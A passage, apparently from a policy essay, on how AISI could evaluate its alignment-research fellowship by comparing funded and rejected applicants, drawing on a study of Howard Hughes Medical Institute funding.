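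The closest thing to a proper evaluation is a study of a scheme that wasn't designed to help people change fields. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and the economist Gustavo Manso compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. Hughes funds people for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. This supports giving proven people time and freedom, but Hughes had chosen them for their outstanding records, and they mostly stayed within the life sciences.

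AISI is well placed to do better because it turned down 41 shortlisted applicants. They had passed the same first stage as the winners and had the same kind of help from sponsors. In three years, AISI could check how many people in each group were still working on alignment and ask independent experts to judge their research without knowing who had won funding. The most informative comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff.

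With 60 winners and 41 losers, AISI could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 58% of winners still working on alignment compared with 30% of losers. It would need several rounds to detect a smaller one. It could also ask the 700 or so people it rejected at the first stage whether they had pursued their ideas anyway, to learn whether rejection had kept them out of the field as well as the programme.
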